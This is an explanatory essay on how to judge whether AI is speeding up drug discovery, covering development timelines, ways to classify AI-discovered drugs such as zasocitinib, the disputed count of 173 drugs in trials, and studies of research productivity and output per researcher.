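# How to Tell Whether AI Is Accelerating Biomedical Discovery

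## How new medicines are made and what acceleration would look like

Drug discovery and development is the work of turning knowledge about a disease into a medicine that doctors may prescribe. It usually takes ten years or more, and most attempts fail. Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, search for molecules that might become drugs, predict toxic effects and help run clinical trials. AI accelerates this work if it produces more useful medical results per year than there would have been without it, or the same results sooner. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, called the counterfactual, so it must be estimated.

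### From a target to an approved drug

Most projects begin with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, on which the drug should act. The review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes how researchers start from genetic or biochemical evidence that links a molecule to the disease. They then validate the target, which means confirming that it plays a part in the disease and that altering it helps. A drug's mechanism of action is the way it produces its effect, usually by blocking or activating a target.

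Chemists next look for a molecule that binds to the target. According to Szalay's OECD essay *AI in drug discovery*, a laboratory can screen hundreds of thousands to millions of small molecules in a few days, and computer searches can cover a billion or far more. A molecule that binds is called a "hit", but it needs much more work before it could become a medicine. In lead optimisation, chemists design, make and test one variant after another to improve how tightly the molecule binds, how selectively it acts, how well it dissolves and how the body absorbs and clears it. They then choose one molecule, the preclinical candidate, for the safety studies that regulators require before any test in people. Those studies, largely in animals, are used to estimate which doses are harmful and which might be beneficial.

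In the United States the developer then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review the plan before human trials begin. The FDA's *Step 3: Clinical Research* sets out the three phases that follow:

- **Phase I** asks how much of the drug people can tolerate and what the immediate side effects are. It usually involves 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients.
- **Phase II** gives the drug to as many as several hundred people with the disease, to look for side effects and early signs that it works. These studies are too small to settle whether it does.
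- **Phase III** asks whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients. It involves 300 to 3,000 people, enough to reveal some of the rarer side effects as well.

The regulator then reviews all the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US health department, gives average lengths of 31 months for the stage before human trials, 28 for Phase I, 34 for Phase II, 38 for Phase III and 16 for FDA review. These add up to a little over twelve years, but the phases overlap. A company typically starts Phase II about 17 months after starting Phase I, without waiting for the last Phase I results. Allowing for overlap at each step, the time from the start of Phase I to approval is about seven years, and the whole path takes about ten. The length of the stage before human trials is the least certain. The Merck Manuals'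 *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* gives a range of 2 to 6.5 years for it, and the review *Trained Immunity* gives 10 to 15 years for the whole path.

### Four things "acceleration" can mean

A programme is the development of one drug for one disease. AI could make each programme shorter, raise its chance of success, increase the number of drugs that reach patients each year, or lead to drugs that help patients more. Claims about AI often switch between these effects, even though one can occur without another.

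Suppose that 500 drugs enter Phase I every year, one in ten succeeds, and the successful ones take seven years to reach the market. That gives 50 approvals a year. If AI cuts the seven years to five and changes nothing else, about 100 drugs, two years' worth, arrive early while the pipeline adjusts. Approvals then return to 50 a year, because 500 drugs still enter Phase I each year and one in ten still succeeds. Patients benefit because each new drug reaches them two years sooner, but a chart of annual approvals would show only a temporary rise. If AI instead raises the success rate from one in ten to one in five, approvals double to 100 a year, though every drug still takes seven years.

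*How Changes to Funding for the NIH...* (Congressional Budget Office, 2025) examines a slowdown in which FDA reviews take nine months longer. If every new drug faced the delay, about 11 would be approved in the first year instead of the 44 the office forecasts for a typical year, because nine months' worth of approvals would move into the next year. The count would recover from the second year, as each year would lose nine months of approvals to the year after but gain nine months from the year before. Review speed would still have a small lasting effect on the number of new drugs, because delay makes drugs costlier to develop and leads companies to give up on a few. The office estimates 3 fewer drugs in the first decade and 10 fewer, or about 2%, in each of the next two.

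*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Bender and Cortés-Ciriano, 2021) compared improvements in time, cost and success rate at each stage, and found that changes in clinical success would do most to bring new drugs to market. A newer analysis by Bender and others reached the same result, and found that improvements in Phase II would have the largest effect. One of its co-authors describes the analysis in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026), and adds that much AI work still goes into the early search for molecules, where data are plentiful. Shaywitz also reports a warning from Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, that scientists who apply AI to biology they barely understand may mostly produce failures faster. In that case, both the time per drug and the chance of success would fall.

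Discovering more drug candidates does not necessarily lead to more approvals either, because somebody has to pay for the trials. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotech investor's essay in The Century of Biology, retells a story from Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio. Liu offered a promising molecule to a large drug company, which replied that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. If that is common, a large increase in AI-designed candidates would mainly add to the number of drugs waiting to be developed.

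Improvements in drug quality are the hardest to detect, because a drug that cures a disease and one that slightly eases it each add one to the year's approvals. The Congressional Budget Office's model also counts drugs without accounting for their safety or value.

### The compression claim in numbers

The most useful yardstick for acceleration is a forecast in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Others in the industry make similar predictions. Dattani and Trefethen's *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying that a cure for all disease is within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so".

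The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast begin when "powerful AI" exists, not when the essay was published. He describes powerful AI as something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", able to do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Even if it arrived in 2026, the forecast period would end between 2031 and 2036, so a lack of dramatic results in 2026 does not refute the forecast.

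Fifty years of progress in five, or a hundred in ten, would be ten times the usual rate. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* lists 46 novel drugs, meaning drugs never before approved or marketed in the United States, and the agency approved 50 in 2024. At ten times that rate, it would approve about 500 a year.

Amodei's tenfold rate applies to major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and he never forecast 500 approvals. He counts roughly one such discovery a year and credits them with more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more intelligence would lead to more of them because a small number of people make most of them, often repeatedly, and because many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used to edit genes. He doesn't predict a hundredfold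 rate because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. To extend his forecast to medicines, he also relies on his belief that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

Phase III trials would be difficult to scale up because they need so many patients. Sertkaya and Berger's averages of 630 patients per Phase III trial and 2.66 such trials per application imply about 1,700 Phase III patients for each drug. At that rate, fifty approvals a year require about 84,000 patients and five hundred would require about 840,000, not counting patients in trials of drugs that fail.

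Amodei argues that trials are large and slow mainly because most drugs barely work. He notes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, a benefit so small that measuring it takes a huge study. Drugs with large effects would need fewer patients and could go from start to finish in about a year. On this view, better drugs would lead to faster trials and more new medicines. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that drug quality and the operational speed of trials are separate problems. It also points out that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early trials, before it can propose the much better drugs that are supposed to speed trials up. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* likewise argues that discoveries take instruments, institutions and real-world data as well as intelligence. These objections are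 more about how soon a tenfold rate could arrive than about whether it ever could.

A modest effect, say 20% more drugs a year, would mean 60 approvals instead of 50. Over a decade that would add 100 medicines, compared with 4,500 at a tenfold rate. Those 100 would matter a great deal to patients but would be easy to miss in the statistics. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), a private tracker, counted 57 approvals by 24 November 2026, 24% more than in the whole of 2025. At the usual pace, drugs approved in 2026 entered trials around 2019, so today's AI can have had little to do with discovering them. Ordinary variation can therefore produce a jump as large as the modest effect, but it could not produce 500 approvals a year.

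### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator, such as the number of promising molecules a team finds in a year, shows a real change within months or a few years. A lagging indicator, such as the number of drugs approved, shows it only after many years.

Leading indicators respond quickly because they measure work close to what AI changes, but that work is far from producing a treatment for patients. Shaywitz notes that public databases hold more than a million molecules known to have some biological activity, while the world has only thousands of marketed drugs. In the past, judging by laboratory tools alone would have led people to expect a boom in new drugs that didn't happen. The Century of Biology points out that the cost of reading DNA fell exponentially and many other tools improved rapidly, while US approvals stayed at around 50 a year and each billion dollars of research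 produced fewer and fewer drugs, a trend the industry calls Eroom's law.

Shaywitz writes that "a proxy is not a shortcut simply because it can be measured sooner." To find out whether an early measure predicts a late one, researchers have to compare the two, which means waiting for the late results at least once.

Changes in basic research can take a very long time to affect the number of new medicines. The Congressional Budget Office also estimated the effects of a permanent 10% cut in the preclinical research grants that the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical science, gives to outside researchers. The number of drugs ready for Phase I would fall by 4.5%, with the full decline taking 12 years. Approvals would drop by 1 drug in the first decade, 9 in the second and 20 in the third. If gains take as long as losses to affect approvals, an AI-driven improvement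 of the same size in basic biology would add one drug in its first ten years. Tools that design molecules are used later in the process and should show results sooner, though their drugs still need about seven years of trials and review.

The table lists six measures, roughly in the order they would show a real effect. The delays are approximate sums of the stage lengths given earlier, counted from the day a team first uses AI to choose a target or design a molecule.

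| Measure | Stage it observes | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Output per researcher | Laboratory research and molecule design | Months to 2 years |
| New targets | Choice of target, confirmed when a first drug against it enters trials | 3 to 6 years |
| Development time | Every stage from first idea to market | 2 to 3 years for the steps before trials, about 10 for the whole path |
| Trial success rates | Phases I to III and review | About 5 years for Phase I, 7 for Phase II, 10 from end to end |
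| Approvals | The regulator's decision | About 10 years |
| Cost per drug | The whole path, including failed programmes | 10 years or more |

AI used later in development can have a visible effect sooner. For example, software that finds suitable patients faster could shorten development time within a single trial. The delays in the table also assume that trials stay as long as they are now. If Amodei is right that very effective drugs could get through trials in about a year, approvals would increase much sooner than the table indicates, and a sharp fall in trial length would be among the first signs.

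## Deciding which drugs count as discovered by AI

Any comparison between AI-discovered drugs and other drugs depends on which drugs count as AI-discovered. IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, points out that FDA approval records do not classify drugs by whether AI helped to find them. A drug is AI-discovered if AI helped substantially in choosing the target, the molecule or the disease to treat, but there is no agreement on how much help is substantial.

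The number of drugs in trials that count as discovered by AI can differ almost threefold depending on whether AI must have discovered the molecule or the target. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in *Drug Discovery Today* that found 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, but only 24 drugs with AI-discovered targets.

### What AI can contribute

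AI can play five main roles in the discovery of a drug:

- It can find the target, by searching biological data for molecules that seem to drive the disease.
- It can design a new molecule to act on a target that people already know.
- It can optimise an existing molecule, for example so that it binds more tightly or lasts longer in the body.
- It can find a new use for a known drug, which the industry calls repurposing. In one project that pharmaphorum's *AI spots drugs that may be repurposed for priority pathogen* (2026) describes, researchers used AI to sift through thousands of drug molecules and found some that act against the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.
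- It can choose which disease, or which group of patients, a molecule should treat.

In a list of drug programmes kept by IQVIA, a company that sells data and research services to drug makers, AI was most often used to design the molecule. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a smaller share of programmes in which AI found the target, and a handful in which it both found the target and designed the molecule. AI did both for rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. Programmes that used AI to choose the disease or the patients also make up a smaller share.

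The role AI played matters because drugs fail for different reasons. A well-designed molecule may be safe and easy for the body to absorb, yet do nothing for patients because its target has little to do with the disease. Good results for drugs that AI designed against known targets are therefore weak evidence that AI can find new targets. A single "AI" category mixes drugs that AI designed with drugs whose targets AI found.

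### A coding scheme

A practical way to classify drugs is to use a table with one row for each programme, meaning one drug for one disease. A row for each drug would be simpler but would lose information. For example, IntuitionLabs reports that the AI company Recursion had positive early results for REC-4881 in an inherited bowel disease in late 2025, a year after it had given the drug lower priority in certain cancers. AI may also have suggested one use of a drug and played no part in another.

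| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Role | Which of the five roles AI played, what kind of software the team used, and which choices people made without it |
| Date | The year AI made its contribution, and the year the programme entered human trials |
| Evidence | A: a scientific paper or patent explains what AI did. B: scientists from the project, or an independent reviewer, describe it in some detail. C: the company makes only a general claim. U: no information either way |

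A role should count only if the software's output affected which target, molecule or disease the team chose. Using a chatbot to summarise papers doesn't meet that test. The date the software was used also matters because "AI" covers very different tools, and a drug with Phase III results in 2026 usually comes from software that is many years old.

The U grade prevents the common mistake of assuming that a programme did not use AI because no AI contribution is known. Many companies never describe how they found a drug.

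Whoever fills in the table should do so before the trial results arrive and should never remove a row. Companies have reason to advertise AI's part in a success and to stop mentioning it after a failure. If 100 AI-discovered drugs enter a trial phase and 40 succeed, the success rate is 40%. If 20 of the failures then lose the AI label, the rate appears to be 40 out of 80, or 50%. Any list should include failures such as VRG50635. Verge Genomics used AI to identify this candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

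The completed table can produce a narrow list and a broad one. The narrow list might include only programmes in which AI found the target or designed a new molecule, with evidence graded A or B. The broad list would include every role and grades A to C. An apparent benefit of AI is more convincing if it appears in both lists.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, the AI-labelled drug closest to approval, is also one of the hardest to classify. It is a daily pill for psoriasis that blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in immune signalling. The trade press often credits AI for the drug; BioSpace, for instance, describes it as "designed with AI".

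The startup Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began working on TYK2 around 2016, according to IntuitionLabs. They mainly used free energy perturbation, which simulates the physics of a molecule and its target to estimate how a small chemical change would affect binding. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at the drug's current owner, Takeda, called this "AI assisted design" in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* and said it greatly increased how many compounds the chemists could design and screen.

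Nimbus, which identified the compound in 2020, is more reluctant to use the label. Its president of research and development, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he would not call the compound the "first AI-approved drug". AI did not find the drug's target, TYK2. Bristol Myers Squibb was developing its own TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, which won approval in 2022.

Zasocitinib itself has done well in trials. Takeda (2026) reports two Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 participants. After 16 weeks, 71% and 69% of the patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% and 13% on a placebo and 32% and 30% on apremilast, an older pill. Serious adverse events occurred in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on the placebo. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks,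 compared with 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review, which is faster than the standard one, and a decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

The trial comparing zasocitinib with Sotyktu is the most informative about the software. Both drugs block TYK2, so the choice of target cannot explain why zasocitinib did better. The advantage probably comes from the molecule or its dose, and Nimbus used its software to improve the molecule. But the trial did not compare methods of discovering drugs, and nobody knows what Nimbus's chemists would have found with simulation alone or with neither tool.

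Zasocitinib therefore belongs on the broad list. It should stay off the narrow one unless Nimbus can show that machine learning, and not the physics simulation, led it to the compound. This decision has a large effect because so few AI-labelled drugs have Phase III results. Roland notes that IQVIA's list has too few to analyse. Leaving zasocitinib off a list may remove its only clear Phase III success.

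### GB-0895

GB-0895, an antibody from Generate Biomedicines for severe asthma, blocks a protein called TSLP, and patients would need an injection only every six months. The company says it "optimized" the antibody with AI to bind tightly to TSLP, act on little else and last longer in the body. This statement covers improving the antibody but not choosing TSLP as the target.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, the antibody is in two Phase III trials, each with a planned 786 participants. The first patient received a dose in January 2026. Generate expects to finish enrolling patients in the first half of 2028, and the trial registry lists estimated dates between late 2028 and early 2029 for the main results. Good results will support using AI to engineer antibodies, but the trials will provide little evidence about whether AI can find new targets.

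### Approvals so far

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, and AIAIAI.FYI's tracker still listed none when the site last checked it on 18 November. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, many headline writers will probably call it the first, but whether they are right will depend on how "discovered by AI" is defined.

A broader definition would put the first approval years earlier. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used its software to pick out baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The FDA approved the drug for some hospitalised COVID-19 patients in May 2022. AI helped to choose the disease, which is enough for the broad list, but it didn't discover or design the molecule, so the approval doesn't contradict the trackers.

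| Programme | Role | Date of AI's contribution | Evidence | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Molecule design, with physics simulation and machine learning | About 2016 to 2020 | B: accounts by scientists at Nimbus and Takeda | Broad |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Optimisation of an antibody | Unknown | C: company statement | Broad |
| Baricitinib, COVID-19 | Repurposing | 2020 | A: letter in *The Lancet* | Broad |

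### Three ways to build a list

The easiest way to identify AI-discovered drugs is to rely on companies' own statements, but even one company's statements can give different totals. Insilico Medicine, which developed rentosertib, said in its December 2025 stock-market filing that 10 of its programmes had clearance for human trials and 7 were in active clinical development. Three months later, its chief executive told CNBC that Insilico had used generative AI to develop at least 28 drugs, nearly half of them already at a clinical stage. A list based on these statements could therefore include 7, 10 or about 13 Insilico drugs. IntuitionLabs reports all of these figures.

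Companies that sell AI or want to attract investors have an incentive to exaggerate its role. Self-description can also miss drugs, as Tummino's reluctance shows, and a large drug company may see no reason to mention software it uses every day.

A second method is to count every drug from an "AI-native" company, one that built its research around AI from the start. This is easy to apply consistently because a company's type is easier to establish than each molecule's history. But such companies may also develop drugs that owe little to AI, and older companies use AI too. Thirteen of the world's 20 largest drug companies had licensed Insilico's software by the time of its filing. Drugs also change owners. Takeda, founded in 1781, bought zasocitinib from Nimbus, so a list based on current owners would leave the drug out.

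This method also risks measuring the effect of company type instead of the effect of AI. AI-native companies are mostly young and small, and they may choose different diseases and risks from a company like Takeda.

IQVIA checks AI's involvement in each programme. Roland calls the result a "carefully vetted set of programs with verified AI involvement", in contrast to a broad self-reported sample. IQVIA also compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of similar size, which removes some of the difference between company types. This is the best of the three methods, and IQVIA used it to find that AI-enabled programmes had higher Phase I success.

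Vetting leaves a small list, however, and Roland's summary gives neither the number of programmes nor the standard of proof. Verifying that a company used AI is also much easier than verifying that it didn't, so some programmes in IQVIA's comparison group may have used AI without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Where the count of 173 comes from

Many articles in 2026 said that more than 173 AI-discovered drugs or programmes were in clinical trials. Live in the Future, a blog, credits the number to an analysis by another blog, humAI.blog, rather than to a trial registry, a regulator or a scientific paper.

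The number usually appears without any rule for what it includes. Readers can't tell whether a programme needed an AI-designed molecule or just an owner that calls itself an AI company, or whether a drug in trials for three diseases counts once or three times. Sources also label the programmes differently, as "AI-discovered" (Live in the Future), "AI-designed" (IntuitionLabs) or "AI-originated" (AIplusInfo). None of these labels fits a drug like baricitinib well, though a loose count might still include it.

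The growth figures that accompany the number are inconsistent. Live in the Future says the count has doubled roughly every 18 months since 2021. Another blog, cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, says it rose from about two dozen in late 2023 to over 173 in early 2026. At the first rate, two dozen drugs would have become about 70 by then. The 2024 analysis had already found 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials, so part of the apparent surge may come from a change in what people counted.

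A better-documented analysis, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs, from 63 companies, that had entered human trials. Sixty of the drugs had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. "AI-enabled" is still a loose term, but outsiders can check whether a drug has entered a trial. That makes 117 a safer figure than 173 for the number of AI drugs that have reached trials, though neither should be used as the denominator of a success rate without a list of the drugs counted.

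### When every programme uses AI

Even a perfect list of AI-discovered drugs becomes less useful as AI spreads, because fewer drugs discovered without AI remain for comparison. In September 2026 Novo Nordisk added Anthropic's models to its drug discovery tools, aiming to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company", according to pharmaphorum's *Novo taps Anthropic's Claude AI for drug discovery* (2026). A month later, pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery & development* (2026) reported a $1.5 billion partnership between AstraZeneca and insitro. But surveys cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI Adoption in Pharma & Biotech* find that 13–30% of companies have fully implemented AI programmes, while most are still testing or planning them.

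Unrecorded AI use in the comparison group hides AI's effect. If the two groups are otherwise alike, then

observed difference = true effect × (share of the AI group that really used AI − share of the comparison group that did).

Suppose that AI raises the chance of success in Phase II from 30% to 40%, a true effect of 10 percentage points. If 90% of the programmes labelled "AI" used it and 10% of the comparison group did, the observed difference is 8 points. If use in the comparison group rises to 60%, the difference falls to 3 points. Once every programme in both groups uses AI, the difference is zero, even though AI still helps each programme as much as before. A shrinking difference could therefore mean that AI is helping less or that more of the comparison group is using it.

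The few companies that still avoid AI may not make a fair comparison either. They might be short of money or work on diseases with too little data for AI to be useful, both of which could affect their results.

Because drugs take so long to develop, the problem will affect trial results later than laboratory work. Many drugs that finish Phase II over the next few years began development before AI use was common, so they can still provide a comparison group if someone records now how their developers found them. For programmes that start in 2026 or later, a record of which tools the team used, when, and for which decisions will be more useful than a simple yes or no.

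## Measuring output per researcher

If AI makes scientists more productive, output per researcher should be one of the first measures to rise. An analyst divides an output, such as papers, validated targets or new drugs, by the number of researchers or the cost of the research. Without that division, a country that merely doubled its research workforce would seem to have become better at research.

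### How economists calculate research productivity

The best-known method comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides the output of new ideas by the "effective number of researchers". That number is research spending divided by the average pay of highly skilled workers, or how many researchers the money could have hired. This measure allows a fair comparison between decades with different salaries, and it includes spending on equipment and software.

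Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, skilled workers earn $100,000, and the field validates 20 targets. It has 1,000 effective researchers and produces 20 targets per 1,000 effective researchers. Ten years later it spends $180 million, pay has risen to $120,000, and it validates 24 targets. It now has 1,500 effective researchers and produces 16 targets per 1,000. Output has risen by 20%, but output per effective researcher has fallen by 20%.

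Adjusting for consumer prices would give a different answer. If prices rose by 10% over the decade, real spending rose by 64% and productivity fell by 27%. Pay usually rises faster than prices over long periods, so adjusting for prices tends to make a decline look steeper. Two studies can therefore produce different estimates of productivity from the same data.

Counting only people becomes more misleading once AI does some of the work, because the count leaves out the cost of computing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models designed small proteins that latch onto a target. In one version, the models could use up to 12,500 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s within a 48-hour session. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the full amount would cost $37,500, or almost four months of a researcher's pay at $120,000 a year.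 A measure based on spending would include this cost.

Bloom and colleagues apply their method to medicine in two ways. The first, which is closely related to Eroom's law, divides the number of new drugs the FDA approves by the drug industry's effective number of researchers. Between 1970 and 2007, research effort rose ninefold and productivity fell by a factor of 11. By 2014, productivity had recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level. These figures come from the 2017 working-paper version of the study.

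The second measure is the number of years of life saved as a disease becomes less deadly. It is the product of the share of deaths the disease causes, the average years of life lost by someone who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. For example, if a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, shortens the lives of those it kills by an average of 12 years, and its death rate falls by 2%, the gain is 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. For all cancers together, the gain peaked at more than 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s.

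Spending on each disease is hard to establish, so Bloom and colleagues divide the years of life saved by the number of medical papers about the disease. Between 1975 and 2006, productivity in cancer research fell by a factor of 1.2 counting all papers, and by 4.8 counting only papers on clinical trials. Years of life saved are much closer to what patients care about than a count of drugs, but they respond far too slowly to show what AI has done since 2020. They also depend on things other than research, such as smoking rates.

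Given these long declines, a field's research productivity can stay flat even when AI is helping it a lot. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity across the US economy has fallen by more than 5% a year since the 1930s. If a field's productivity would have fallen by 5% a year without AI but instead stays level for ten years, it ends up 67% higher than it would have been.

### More papers per scientist

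Bloom and colleagues treat papers as a sign of effort, but most large studies of AI treat them as output. If AI made papers easier to write and changed nothing else, the first approach would show productivity falling and the second would show it rising.

The largest of these studies, which *Nature* has accepted, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, including biology and medicine, from 1980 to 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified 310,957 (0.75%). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

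The threefold gap probably overstates AI's effect, because prolific scientists are more likely to be in the AI group by chance. Hao and colleagues put scientists in that group if they had published at least one paper that used AI. If such papers were spread at random through the literature, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of writing at least one, compared with 2% for a scientist with three. The gap remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison can't correct for differences that appear later. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

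They also report that papers using AI had 5.57 authors on average, compared with 6.90 for other papers. Dividing each paper equally among its authors gives the AI papers 24% more output per author, much less than the headline figure. Even this difference may have little to do with AI, since analysing existing data often takes fewer people than running experiments.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. They mapped papers so that similar ones lay close together, then measured how widely samples of them were spread. AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that they were not building on each other's work. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. If so, the range of topics a field explores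 could shrink even as each scientist publishes more.

Most of that evidence concerns older forms of machine learning. For chatbots and other large language models, the main study is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It covers 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, identified the words it used unusually often, and looked for the same pattern in newer abstracts. They then compared each author's output before and after that author's first paper with signs of AI writing, using similar authors without such a paper as a comparison group.

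On bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, adopting AI was associated with a 52.9% increase in papers. The increase was 36.2% on a server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and 59.8% on one for the social sciences. Among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, it was 89.3%. Kusumegi and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that AI helped mainly by making it easier to write in English, which is hardest for non-native speakers.

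Faster writing probably doesn't account for the whole increase in biology. To publish 52.9% more papers in the same working time, a scientist must spend 35% less time on each. If experiments take as long as before, writing must have taken up at least 35% of the work, and if it took up little more than that, AI must have eliminated nearly all of it. Some scientists may also have used AI for analysis, or to write up results they would otherwise have left unpublished. Others may simply have had a productive year, which would also have given the detection software more papers in which to find signs of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues warn about this problem and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

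The extra papers may also be worse. Among preprints without signs of AI writing, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers are therefore losing polished writing as a rough sign of careful work while they have more papers to read.

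*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reported a more favourable result, finding that research using AI tends to be more novel and to attract more citations in both the short and long term. The benefit depended on how scientists used AI, and research that adapted it creatively to a field did well on both novelty and citations. These measures are better evidence than a count of papers, but a novel, widely cited finding can still be wrong.

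Suppose a department publishes 100 papers a year and other laboratories could reproduce 60 of them. With AI, it publishes 150, of which 60 are still reproducible. Papers per scientist have risen by half, but the department has produced no additional reliable findings, and readers have 50 more unreliable papers to sort through.

### The materials study that MIT disavowed

A paper from late 2024 seemed to provide the evidence missing from paper counts. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described how a company with more than 1,000 researchers introduced an AI tool. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*, the paper credited the tool with increases of 44% in new materials, 39% in patent filings and 17% in product innovations, compared with teams that didn't have it.

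The results spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that The Economist and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it but later developed doubts about the research and took them to the university. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, they say the paper was already widely discussed in the literature on AI and science, although no refereed journal had published it.

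After a confidential review, MIT announced on 16 May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers had left the university by then. MIT did not publish the details of its review, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong. Anyone assessing the evidence on AI should leave out the paper's figures and check whether later reviews and forecasts relied on them.

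The reported gains were not outlandish. The 44% increase in materials is smaller than the increase in biology preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues later found. Readers had no good way to test the figures without access to the company's records. A credible study of a laboratory should let other researchers check:

- the name of the laboratory, or a statement from a named auditor who has confirmed with the laboratory that the data are real
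- who received the AI tool, when they received it and who decided, since managers may give it to their best teams first
- every output with its date and the rule for counting it, starting several years before the tool arrived
- the hours and money each team used, including computing and outside contractors
- the projects each team abandoned
- the code that turns these records into the published results.

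Companies will rarely release records about molecules they have not yet patented, but they could let an independent group repeat the analysis on company computers and publish the result, whatever it is.

### Discoveries per hour

Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that its AI, Claude, had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude, working as autonomous agents, searched a DNA database for 21 hours.

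The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the 20 that looked most interesting. One of these, which Anthropic named ART, comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters. The repeats resemble the ones in CRISPR.

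It is tempting to turn this into a rate of discovery, but the rate depends on what counts as a discovery.

| What counts as the output | Number | Rate per hour of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate systems | 3,500 | 167 |
| Candidates with a written report | 20 | About 1 |
| Announced discovery | 1 | 0.05 |
| New system with a known function | 0 | 0 |

As of mid-October, nobody knew what ART does. In Anthropic's laboratory, an infecting virus copied the repeats into separate short RNA molecules, which suggests they have some purpose. Nothing yet shows that the system can edit genes. The same was true of CRISPR for decades, so ART could still turn out to be very important, or to have no practical use.

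The 21-hour figure is just as misleading, because the search ran 950 agents and used about 20,000 agent-hours, equal to ten years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic had also formed a research group in the spring and built a laboratory, where human scientists ran the experiments. If the six people who wrote the technical report had each spent five months on the project, their work alone would total two and a half person-years. A fair rate would also include searches that found nothing, since a company is much more likely to announce the successful ones.

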